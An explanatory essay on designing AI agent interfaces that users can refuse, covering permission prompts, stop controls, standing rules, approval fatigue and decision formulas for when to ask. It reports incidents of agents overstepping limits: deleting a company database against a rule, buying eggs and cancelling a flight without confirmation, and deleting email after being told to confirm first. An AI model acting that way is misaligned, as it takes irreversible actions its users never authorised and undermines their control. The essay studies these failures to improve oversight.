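# Designing AI interfaces that people can refuse

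## What makes a refusal real

An AI agent is a system that carries out steps itself, such as sending a message, buying a ticket or deleting a file, instead of only answering questions. Pattie Maes, who built early agents at the MIT Media Laboratory, explained the name in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), a debate with the interface researcher Ben Shneiderman. She said an agent acts on a person's behalf while the person does other things, much as a travel agent does. This saves work, but it also means the agent sends messages and spends money in a person's name while they aren't watching, and sometimes against their wishes.

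A refusal is a person's decision not to have an AI system act, advise or continue. Whether it changes anything depends heavily on the interface. The person needs a chance to say no, a control for doing so, and a system that responds when they use it.

Suppose a woman gives an AI assistant access to her inbox, calendar and credit card. She texts it requests, and it answers routine mail, books her travel and orders household goods. Products like this already exist. Skift, a travel news service, described Instinct, a new assistant that books trips, monitors fares and rebooks after a few text messages. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) reports that users can connect it to a credit card, Google Workspace, a password manager and the workplace chat tool Slack. The woman in our example has a flight to Denver on Thursday, and on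 Tuesday her client hints that the meeting may move to Friday.

### Four points at which she can say no

A user can refuse an action before the assistant takes it. Suppose the assistant finds a Friday flight and sends a permission prompt asking her to allow or deny the change to her booking, and she taps "deny". She may also have refused weeks earlier by setting a standing rule that the assistant must never change a booking. Refusing at this stage takes the least effort because she has nothing to repair.

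She can interrupt the assistant during the task. Moving the trip means cancelling the old seat, booking the new one, changing the hotel dates and writing to the client. If she sees the assistant addressing that last message to the client's whole department, she can press a stop button, which halts the agent whatever the model decides. The button helps only if she is watching and the task lasts long enough for her to react. *AI agents behaving badly*, from ICAEW, the accountancy institute for England and Wales, recounts how an agent at PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, deleted the company's database in nine seconds while the founder, who was monitoring it, could do nothing.

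After an AI acts, the user can undo the action, correct it or forbid a repeat. These options help less when the action is hard to reverse. A calendar entry can be moved back, but a cancelled seat may be available again only at a higher fare, and an email can't be taken back once the client has read it. Direct Message News reported that an Instinct user in Los Angeles paid a $200 cancellation fee for a restaurant table he had never authorised the bot to book.

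She can also avoid using the assistant by disconnecting her accounts or never connecting them. Her client has no such option, although the assistant writes to him too. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders who have never interacted with it. Airline passengers can be such bystanders. Gatemand (2026) wrote in *Airline's AI rebooks passengers without asking* that American Airlines' rebooking system was moving people off flights they could still make, with no human checking its work.

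Published advice covers these four points unevenly. Cohoon (2026), a user experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, divides user control into planning, executing and evaluating an AI system's actions. These roughly match before, during and after, but leave out the decision not to use the system. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for agents that accompany a person over long periods, has a wider list of controls. It says users should be able to refuse, pause, correct, delete, revoke or reverse an agent's memories as well as its actions. In the Denver case, if the assistant has stored "prefers Friday flights" after one bad guess, undoing the booking doesn't remove that memory, and the assistant could make the same mistake again.

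### Five conditions

A control can sit on the screen at every one of these points and still fail in use. Five questions make a working test:

- Does the chance to refuse come in time?
- Does the person understand what she is refusing?
- Is refusing as easy as accepting?
- Does the refusal take effect?
- Is refusing free of penalty?

This list draws on design guidance and was not issued by a standards body. Its main source is *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), which condensed more than 150 recommendations into 18 for Microsoft. Several of the 18 apply directly to refusal. Designers should make unwanted AI services easy to dismiss or ignore, make mistakes easy to correct, show users how their actions will affect the system's later behaviour, and provide global controls over what the system monitors and does.

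None of the 18 guidelines in Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* covers what a person loses by refusing. That question comes from writing on consent. In *Yes*, a paper about social platforms, Lee, Im and colleagues (2021) say consent should be voluntary, informed, revertible, specific and unburdensome. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023) applies the same five ideas to voice assistants. Microsoft cautions that its guidelines are not a simple checklist and that designers will have to trade some off against others, which is also true of the five questions here.

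An agent most visibly fails to give people time to refuse when it treats a question as an order. According to Direct Message News, an Instinct user described on X how they asked what it would cost to cancel a flight and the assistant cancelled it. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes an earlier case with OpenAI's agent Operator. The reporter asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, then walked away from his computer. Minutes later his credit card app showed a purchase of $31.43. OpenAI's safeguards required confirmation before any purchase, but no request appeared. This is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. The reporter had also unknowingly missed an earlier chance to refuse when he logged Operator in to the grocery services, which gave it the cards he had saved there.

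A prompt that arrives in time can still omit facts the person needs to decide. For example, "Change booking?" doesn't tell a traveller that the old fare is non-refundable. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a law firm's note on travel bots, suggests that before a high-risk purchase the traveller should confirm the destination, dates, number of travellers, total price and cancellation terms. "Are you sure?" includes none of these details. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) is stricter, treating consent as valid only if the person gives it with full attention and has true beliefs that include the relevant facts.

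A refusal can fail because people misunderstand what a setting controls. In November 2025 the security firm Malwarebytes (2025) had to correct its article *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power "smart features"*. Google had reworded and moved some existing settings. Many people, including the firm's writers, who study such settings for a living, took this to mean that Google might train AI models on their mail and had opted them in automatically. On a closer look, this did not appear to be so. Anyone who switched the features off for that reason was refusing something the switch apparently did not control.

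Amershi and colleagues word two of their guidelines in parallel, efficient invocation and efficient dismissal, which suggests that a rough measure of ease is to compare the number of steps it takes to get a service with the number it takes to get rid of it. The University of Michigan's help page on Google lists three settings that a person must change to turn off smart features across an account, while keeping them on requires no changes. In the assistant's inbox, the imbalance could be smaller, such as a large button that sends the drafted reply beside a faint link that opens a form asking for a reason for declining. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* uses the term "consent theatre" for experiences that companies design to make users more likely to click "accept".

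Whether a refusal takes effect depends a good deal on where the software stores it. Some agents keep it as text in the prompt, the instructions a language model receives along with the user's request. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), an examination of companion and assistant systems, gives the example of GAIA, whose prompt includes an instruction not to repeat offers the user has declined. The refusal then lasts only as long as the model follows the instruction, which models do not always do. PocketOS's agent broke a rule against destructive commands that the user had not explicitly requested. TechRadar's *OpenClaw should terrify anyone who thinks AI agents are ready* describes another agent that went on deleting a researcher's email after she had told it to confirm first.

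The alternative is to enforce the rule in ordinary program code outside the model. If the woman forbids purchases, the payment tool checks her rule each time the agent tries to pay and blocks the attempt, whatever text the model has produced. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes designs like this, with fixed gates around certain actions and flexible reasoning everywhere else. But a gate can still be given the wrong rule. The assistant Leon turns a refusal into a lasting rule, but it relies on a model to decide whether the user has refused. *A Life of Its Own* points out that the model could mistake a reply such as "maybe later" for a refusal, or fail to recognize it as one.

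A refusal also has to apply to whatever is already under way. If the woman calls off a dinner reservation in Denver, another agent working on the same trip may carry on as though she still consented, and a booking service may already have stored her address. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a Google payment protocol that records the information each participant in a transaction received. These records are useful in a dispute, but they do not stop the purchase.

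Penalty is the hardest of the five to define, because some losses are unavoidable when someone refuses. If the woman keeps her calendar to herself, the assistant cannot schedule around it. A penalty is a loss beyond what refusing the function requires. Malwarebytes lists sorting mail into categories among Gmail's smart features, and the University of Michigan page lists Smart Reply, which suggests answers. If one switch controls both, a person who turns it off loses both. Losing the sorting is unavoidable for someone who wants no software reading her mail, since sorting requires reading, but it is a penalty for someone who only wanted to stop the suggested replies and loses the sorting because the two features share a switch.

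Refusing can also be socially difficult. *A Life of Its Own* observes that declining a message from a companion agent may feel more like rebuffing someone than turning off a feature. The companion app Miru includes refusals in the agent's record of its closeness to the user. That record may keep affecting how the app treats her, and the paper found no code that shows it to her.

### What each question costs

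Designers were arguing about how much to hand over to software long before language models. In the 1997 debate, Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects through rapid, incremental and reversible steps and see each result at once. He held that people who feel in control will take responsibility for what they do. Maes replied that people have too much to keep track of and must delegate; even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still would not fix it. She accepted giving up control over details, but insisted that "users must never feel out of control" and regarded the two approaches as complementary. Eric Horvitz's later work on mixed-initiative systems takes a middle position, letting either the person or the program start an action. As Amershi and colleagues summarise it, the program compares the expected benefits and drawbacks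 of acting on an uncertain guess with those of waiting for the user. Direct manipulation needs few special features for refusal, since hardly anything happens until the user acts. Delegation removes that protection, and permission prompts and stop controls restore some of it.

A system shows deference when it gives way to the user's wishes, whether by asking first or by complying. Paternalism is interference with a person's choice for that person's own good. The same question can be deferential or paternalistic. "This fare is non-refundable. Book it?" is deferential if the user may not know the terms. It becomes paternalistic if the user has already said yes twice and the assistant asks a third time because it rates the purchase unwise.

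An interface that defers to people must also be usable, meaning that people can easily learn it and get their work done with it. Shneiderman proposed measuring usability by how long people take to learn a task, how fast they perform it, how often they make errors and how well they remember how to do it over time, with satisfaction as a secondary measure. A permission prompt puts these measures in conflict, because it may prevent an error but always slows the task.

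Each question protects a choice but takes time and attention, and the attention it uses up makes the next refusal less likely. A needless question therefore weakens the protection that useful ones provide. Suppose the assistant takes 40 steps in a day and the woman would object to two of them. If it asks about all 40, the right answer is yes 38 times, and by the afternoon she may be approving without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. If it asks only about the five steps that spend money or write to strangers, she has time to read every prompt. But if one of the two unwanted steps falls outside those five, she can't refuse it beforehand.

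An agent that asks more often may still not ask at the right moment. Operator stopped to ask for the reporter's passwords but not before paying for the $31 eggs, and he counted its constant pausing for information among its biggest limitations. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on permission decisions in software work, recommends making important actions easier to review without constantly interrupting the user. Standing rules can replace some of the questions if they decide something. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) advises designers to make clear what a rule settles in advance and what it leaves for later. If the woman's rule for bookings is "always ask", it leaves every decision for later, and she will still get a prompt about the Friday flight.

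## Deciding which actions need the user's permission

If needless questions make users pay less attention to useful ones, a designer has to choose which actions deserve a permission prompt. One way is to sort actions by kind and ask about the risky kinds. Another is to estimate, for each action, whether asking would do less harm than the mistakes it would prevent. Sorting is easier to explain to users, but estimating also accounts for how often the assistant gets things wrong.

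### A procedure for sorting actions

How much people will delegate to an AI agent depends on the task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 uses of AI agents and found them more willing to delegate travel and communication than health. But people may still want an agent to ask before it sends an email. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 students carry out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. After the agent emailed a professor, the students rated their wish to be asked first at 4.65 out of 5 on average. The average was 2.40 for a task with higher stakes, identifying which file to submit for a grade. In that task the agent only named a file, which the student could check before submitting it.

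Many of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wrote that they wanted an AI to do much of a task while they kept the final say. Someone can be happy to delegate "communication" and still want to approve each message. So it makes more sense to set permissions for single actions, such as drafting, sending and paying, than for whole areas of life.

The procedure below combines criteria from several sources. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* ranks actions by possible harm and by how easily someone can reverse the outcome. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* adds the sensitivity of the data and whether the effect reaches beyond the user's own environment. For each action the agent can take, the designer answers five questions:

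1. Can the user undo it, how, until when, and what remains afterwards?
2. What would it cost her in money or time if she didn't want it?
3. Does it affect anyone else?
4. Does it open or pass on data that she considers sensitive?
5. Does her request leave several options that only her taste can decide between?

The agent can take an action without asking if it is cheap, easy to undo, affects only the user and involves no sensitive data, and record it in a log she can read. If any of these conditions isn't met, it should ask first. If the choice between options is only a matter of taste, the agent should show them and let her pick, because a yes-or-no prompt would hide the alternatives. The user should carry out a few actions herself. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), a study of the effects of agents' actions in phone apps, gives the example of deleting an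 account that nobody can restore.

Here is the procedure applied to six actions in the Denver case:

| Action | Undo | Cost if unwanted | Other people | Data | Taste | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for Friday flights | Nothing to undo | None | No | Ordinary | No | Go ahead |
| Put a tentative hold on Friday in her own calendar | One step | Seconds | No | Ordinary | No | Go ahead and log it |
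| Choose between two Friday flights at the same price | Easy until purchase | None in money | No | Ordinary | Yes | Show both |
| Cancel the Thursday seat and buy the Friday one | Only at a new fare | Perhaps hundreds of dollars | No | Card details | No | Ask first |
| Tell the client that Friday suits her | Impossible once he reads it | Hard to price | Yes | Her plans | Partly | Ask first, showing the text and recipients |
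| Read her bank transactions to set a hotel budget | She can't make the agent unsee them | None in money | No | Financial | No | Ask first |

Four of the six actions involve her, but the assistant can ask her to choose a flight and approve the purchase in one prompt, so it interrupts her only three times. The answers also depend on details such as how her calendar is set up. If it is shared and a new entry sends invitations to colleagues, the tentative hold affects other people and needs permission.

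Reversibility is the hardest of the five to judge. The experts whom Zhang and colleagues consulted began with three grades and decided that they were too simple. Some actions can be undone only until a deadline, such as a message that the sender can retract for two minutes. Others get harder to reverse in stages, as when an order ships. Undoing an action can also leave traces, such as a confirmation email. Two trained annotators who labelled the same actions agreed on reversibility only 55.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% for how closely a person should be involved. A designer should therefore record the steps, deadline and price of undoing an action. For the hotel booking, "Free until 6 p.m. on Wednesday, then one night's charge" is more useful than the label "reversible".

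A developer can't always label an action in advance. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent system built around human review, has developers mark each action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. Clicking is marked "maybe" because its effect depends on the button, and a language model judges each case. Models make mistakes in this kind of sorting. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports a test in which a model sorted software tools by their consequences and the researcher simulated a ban on each category. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed.

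People differ in which data they consider sensitive. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict people's privacy choices, summarises a study in which 203 people in the US set data permissions for an imagined assistant. Their choices varied widely, and the same person might share their location with one app but not with another. The woman may be happy for the assistant to read her bank transactions to find a duplicate charge, but object to it reading them to work out a hotel budget. A designer can set a cautious default for financial data, but should tie each permission to a purpose.

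### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

Sorting shows which actions could do harm, but not how likely the user is to want them. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that took this likelihood into account. LookOut read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

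The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, and let u stand for the value of an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. Then:

Value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Value of doing nothing = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

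Acting is the better choice when p, the probability that the user wants the action, is greater than L ÷ (L + B), where B is what she gains from a wanted action and L is what she loses from an unwanted one. If the possible loss is nine times the possible gain, the system should be 90% sure before it acts.

Asking adds a third option with its own values. Suppose the assistant is considering whether to move the Denver meeting in her calendar, with these invented utilities:

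| | She wants the change | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Doing nothing is best when p is below 20%, asking is best between 20% and about 83%, and acting is best above that. An unwanted change to the flight is worth 0, compared with 0.4 for the calendar entry, so the assistant needs to be 90% sure before it changes the flight without asking.

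These thresholds change with the user's circumstances. The threshold for acting rises when she is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action is then worse, and falls when she is in a hurry, because a missed action is then worse. LookOut let users change how readily it interrupted them by setting either the utilities or the two thresholds directly.

### When a question is worth its cost

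Horvitz gives asking a single value for each case, which leaves out whether the user reads the question and answers it correctly. A simpler rule brings this out. Suppose an agent is about to act and can either go ahead or ask first. Let:

- c be the cost of asking, including the time she needs to return to what she was doing
- p be the chance that she wants the action
- d be the catch rate, the share of unwanted actions that she refuses when asked
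- H be the loss from an unwanted action

If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is (1 − p) × H. If it asks, she pays c every time, and some unwanted actions still get past her, so the expected loss is c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × H. Asking is better when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

c < (1 − p) × d × H

Suppose a question takes the user 10 seconds to answer, and an unwanted flight change means 60 minutes on the phone to the airline. If she catches 90% of unwanted changes when asked, asking saves time on average when more than about 3 changes in 1,000 are unwanted, since 10 ÷ (0.9 × 3,600) is roughly 0.003. If she catches only 13.6%, a measured rate whose source is given under "Testing with users whether they can refuse", asking saves time only when more than about 20 in 1,000 are unwanted.

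By the same calculation, the calendar hold can go ahead without asking her. If an unwanted hold takes a minute to fix, and she would catch 90% of them when asked, nearly one hold in five would have to be unwanted before a 10-second question saved time overall. She can ignore an unwanted flight search, so no error rate would justify asking about one.

A low catch rate makes asking less worthwhile, but it doesn't make the action safer. Suppose 1 flight change in 100 is unwanted, and the expected loss is therefore 36 seconds per change. A prompt she reads carefully prevents about 32 seconds of that loss. One she mostly approves without reading prevents about 5, which is less than the 10 seconds it takes. Dropping the second prompt saves her some time but leaves the full 36-second expected loss. The designer would do better to write a clearer prompt, or to reduce H by holding the cancellation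 for a few minutes so that she can still withdraw it.

The formula also leaves out wanted actions that the user refuses by mistake. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who had to approve every step let through 94.1% of the actions their task required, so they refused about 6%, though some of those refusals may have been deliberate. If each refusal loses the user five minutes, asking about a wanted action takes almost 18 seconds longer on average. In the flight example with a 90% catch rate, asking would then be worthwhile only when more than 8 or 9 changes in 1,000 are unwanted, instead of 3.

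The other weak point is p. A designer can estimate it from past approvals, but each kind of action needs a separate estimate. The 34 participants just described all saw the same seven actions that their task hadn't called for. Thirty allowed a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, while seven allowed a public post about their travels. Both actions reach other people, so the sorting procedure would put them in the same group. Approvals also overstate what people want if some people click "allow" without reading. The formula also treats each prompt separately, although approval fatigue is likely to lower the catch rate for later ones.

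### Checking a task with many steps

Rebooking the Denver trip takes several steps, and an early mistake carries over into the later ones. If the assistant picks the wrong date for the flight, it will probably book the hotel for the wrong date too. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out how often a person should check such a task while it runs. Their checks come after the agent has carried out a step, whereas a permission prompt comes before.

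They began by watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. Most runs followed the same cycle:

- **Confirm:** the person looks at the result and decides whether it is right.
- **Diagnose:** if it is wrong, they go through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
- **Correct:** they tell the agent what to do instead.
- **Redo:** the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

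In one travel task, the agent logged that it had clicked July 4 as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9. A user who checks only at the end has to go through the whole history to find that click, but checking after every step removes much of the benefit of delegating.

The model finds the schedule with the lowest expected time. Suppose the person knows that everything up to step i is right and will next check at step j. Let V(x) be the shortest expected time needed to finish when everything up to step x is known to be right. The expected time is:

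T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. If the check finds no error, she continues from j. If the first error was at step m, she inspects each step from i + 1 to m, explains the correction and waits while the agent repeats steps m to j. She then continues from m − 1, the last step she knows to be right, because the repeated steps may contain new errors. The formula is recursive because the time remaining at one point depends on the time remaining at others. A program solves it by starting at the last step, where there is always a check, and working backwards.

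In a test of the schedule, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person did every task once with intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent's error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

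The result probably overstates the saving in ordinary use. Six of each person's seven trials contained a planted error, while the reliability figures in the researchers' model imply an error in about two runs out of three. When a run has no error, the extra checks only take time. The model also assumes that a person who checks will always notice a mistake, but in the earlier study with eight people, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 runs.

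The study assumed its agent got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, based on agents that newer ones have since overtaken. More reliable agents need fewer checks. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule had a check at nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right or fewer, and only a check at the end when it got 99% right. But people also give better agents longer tasks. At 99% per step, the chance of finishing without an error is about 85% for a 16-step task and about 37% for a 100-step task, so intermediate checks could become worthwhile again on the longer task.

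A later check can't replace a permission prompt when an action can't be reversed. In the model, repeating a step takes seconds, which is realistic for a wrong item in a shopping cart but not for an email the client has already read. Zhou and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest that future work study mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

### When only taste separates the options

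Some choices have no wrong answer, so checking for errors won't catch them. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind or low-vision user who asked an agent for the cheapest sparkling water. Several products shared the lowest price. The agent followed the instruction by picking one, but the user lost the chance to choose because it didn't mention that the others had different flavours or better ratings.

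In a week-long study, four blind and low-vision people used an agent for everyday web tasks. Of 576 requests that the agent could have carried out, 13% left several valid options open and another 19% lacked necessary details, such as a travel date. In 95% of the cases discussed in follow-up interviews about tasks like these, the participants hadn't realised that there were several options. A stop button would not have helped them in those cases, because they had no reason to press it.

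The researchers then built Morae, an agent that pauses at such points. Before each step, it checks whether several options fit the request or whether the request is incomplete. If neither is true, it continues. Otherwise, it first collects any information the user still needs to decide, then pauses and creates a short form listing the options and how they differ.

Ten other blind and low-vision people compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator and a simpler agent called TaxyAI. Morae was the slowest of the three, averaging 129 seconds per task against 87 with Operator. But participants using Morae completed more tasks and made more choices that matched their preferences, an average of 4.03 against 2.98.

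Deciding when to pause remained difficult. In a separate test on 256 tasks, about 60% of Morae's pauses came at the right point, and it paused at about 70% of the points where it should have. It succeeded on 44.8% of the tasks that needed no pause, compared with 55.5% for Operator, partly because Morae sometimes stopped without reason. Morae ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so a newer one may well be better at choosing when to pause. It would still lack information about how much a particular person cares about a choice, such as the flavour of sparkling water. One participant was comfortable letting the agent carry on and suggested that each user set how often it pauses.

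In the Denver case, two Friday flights may cost the same, but one leaves at 6 a.m. and the other at noon. The assistant should show the user both. If she always takes the later flight, the assistant can stop asking once it has learned this or she has told it once.

### Actions that need permission whatever the sum says

The asking formula and Zhou's schedule both measure success by time saved. One can object that saving a person's time is different from respecting her choice. In the formula, asking is useful only when it stops an unwanted action, so her wish to decide for herself has no weight. With the flight example's figures, an assistant following the formula would message a client without asking her if it were 99.9% sure that she wanted the message sent.

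Pochampally and colleagues found evidence that people value being asked. They use the term "delegation regret" for regretting that an agent acted without permission even though it did the job well. All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task, though most considered the email adequate or good. One had told the agent to send the message and still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. The evidence is limited because the participants were all computer science undergraduates and the email task differed from the others in several ways, so the study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of writing to another person. People who say they want to be asked may also tire of answering every prompt over a month of use.

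Nobody has measured this regret in minutes, so a designer who added it to H would have to make up a figure. A large enough figure would justify asking permission for almost any action.

A better reply is to use the formula for most actions but require permission for a few categories whatever the formula's result. Operator's policy worked this way. According to OpenAI, it required explicit confirmation before actions such as financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events, and barred the agent from buying or selling stocks. For the woman's assistant, a reasonable list would be spending her money, writing to other people in her name, deleting anything permanently and opening her financial records or private messages. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested four similar categories with people who don't write software, so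 an interface can state these in ordinary words.

Program code needs to enforce such a list. OpenAI wrote of "encouraging the model to adhere" to its policy, but Operator still bought the $31 eggs without asking.

The list also has to stay short, because a fixed category includes trivial cases along with serious ones. "Spending her money" covers a $3 train ticket as well as a $600 flight, and approving every ticket could cause approval fatigue before the flight comes up. She can avoid this with a standing rule that allows train tickets under $10. The assistant then buys the ticket without asking, under a permission she gave and can withdraw.

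## Asking permission so that people can say no

After deciding which actions need permission, a designer must still decide when and how the user gives it. The woman with the Denver trip could approve each step as it comes up, approve one plan for the whole rebooking, set standing rules weeks beforehand, or leave the checking to a second AI model. Many products combine these. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works and 14 apply rules that people write in advance.

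### Four ways to give permission

A prompt for every action lets the user see the facts before she decides. By the time the assistant asks to buy the Friday ticket, it can show her the flight, the fare and the cancellation terms, so she doesn't have to predict them. It then waits for her answer before doing anything. The drawback is the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to a programming agent can set off dozens, one for each file change or command. One participant in the first study by Zhou and colleagues would rather have done the task themselves than check every step.

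A plan shows her all the steps before the agent takes any of them. She might notice that it would cancel her Thursday seat before the client has confirmed the new date, which a prompt about only the Friday ticket might not reveal. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that programming agents write. The practitioners put more effort into planning when the work was large, unfamiliar or sensitive, and often sent small changes straight to the agent. But six of the ten described skimming or rushing their review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the result or expected to check it later. One thought that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them 30 minutes.

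Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of almost 17,000 runs in which programming agents often departed from the plans they were given. A plan also can't include facts that aren't known yet, such as the fare at the moment of purchase. The woman's approval should therefore come with limits, such as "a Friday flight for up to $250 more", and code should make the assistant ask again before exceeding them.

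Standing rules reduce the number of questions while leaving the decision with the user. She can set them when she has time to think, and software can apply them to every later action. But she has to anticipate cases she hasn't met. "Never spend money" would block a $3 train ticket, while "always allow" would let through a flight she doesn't want.

In automated review, a second model checks an action before it happens and allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user. The second model doesn't get tired, and it can recognise a dangerous technical command that the user would not. It also lets a long task continue while the user is at dinner. But it makes mistakes, and the user may be unable to tell why it allowed something.

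### Why people approve 97% of prompts and reject 39% of plans

The best-known figures on approval fatigue come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which reports that users of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic was arguing for its own product. It was announcing that automated review would replace most of the prompts, and it offered the 97% as a sign that many people click through them without thinking.

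A high approval rate doesn't prove this. In the earlier example, the assistant took 40 steps in a day and the woman objected to two. Even if she read every prompt carefully, she would approve 95% of them. Anthropic says that most of its prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

Better evidence comes from how people's behaviour changes with repetition. In a test Anthropic commissioned of 1,053 paid testers, people refused fewer dangerous commands after they had answered many prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* found the same tendency in software practitioners' own accounts, drawn from 18 interviews between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115 people. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking alike.

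One of several possible explanations for the gap between prompts and plans is that a plan contains more steps to object to. Suppose a user objects to 3% of an agent's steps, whether she sees them in individual prompts or in a plan. If a plan has 16 steps and her objections are independent, she will object to something in about 39% of plans. Both of Anthropic's figures could therefore arise even if she is equally attentive in both cases.

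Rejecting a plan may also be milder than refusing an action. Developers often send a plan back to have it changed, and they lose little because the work hasn't started. Denying a command halfway through a task can leave the work stuck. A plan also tends to arrive while the user is thinking about the task, in language she can read, whereas a permission prompt may interrupt her with a line of code. And people who ask for a plan may already intend to review it.

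The two percentages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and the 39% may not hold elsewhere. Felder and colleagues cite another programming system, HULA, whose users approved 82% of its plans. Showing people a plan gives them a better opportunity to refuse, but the 39% doesn't prove that they use that opportunity well.

On 14 August, automated review became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team subscriptions, though users who had already chosen another setting kept it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. The company says its published figures cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well automated review suits someone who uses Claude for email or travel. It also says the system doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to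 live systems themselves.

People who stop reviewing each action may still keep control of an AI agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of individual actions as "already showing strain", but also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users both approve more actions automatically and interrupt their agents more often. Some of them may be refusing by interrupting the agent instead of declining a prompt, which works only if they notice the problem in time.

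### An experiment with standing rules

If people tire of prompts, it seems sensible to let them decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested that idea against two alternatives. Its author, Ting Yan, recruited US residents online in August 2026, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and analysed results from 113 people.

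Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, calendar entries and trip preparations. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The participant's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, including buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading private messages.

The three groups gave permission in different ways:

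- **Prompt for every action:** participants allowed or denied all 18.
- **Automated review:** a model had allowed eight actions in advance and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules:** participants chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and opening private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and went ahead.

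| | Prompt for every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than prompting for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and let through about 1.4 more cases per person. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time they saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

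The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to the participants. Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133. Only 15 others went ahead automatically.

People with standing rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, while people who were prompted for every action approved 40.3%. Part of the difference arises because anyone who had chosen "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so the strongest objectors are missing from the 66.8%. But even counting the overreach that the rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60.4% went ahead for people with standing rules. Perhaps people who had just set rules assumed that anything reaching them was within bounds, but the experiment didn't collect their reasons.

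Yan notes that "ask" was often a reasonable choice. A rule of "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. Neither of the two actions involving private information was necessary, so participants would have lost nothing by choosing "never" for those. But they couldn't have known this when they set the rule, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

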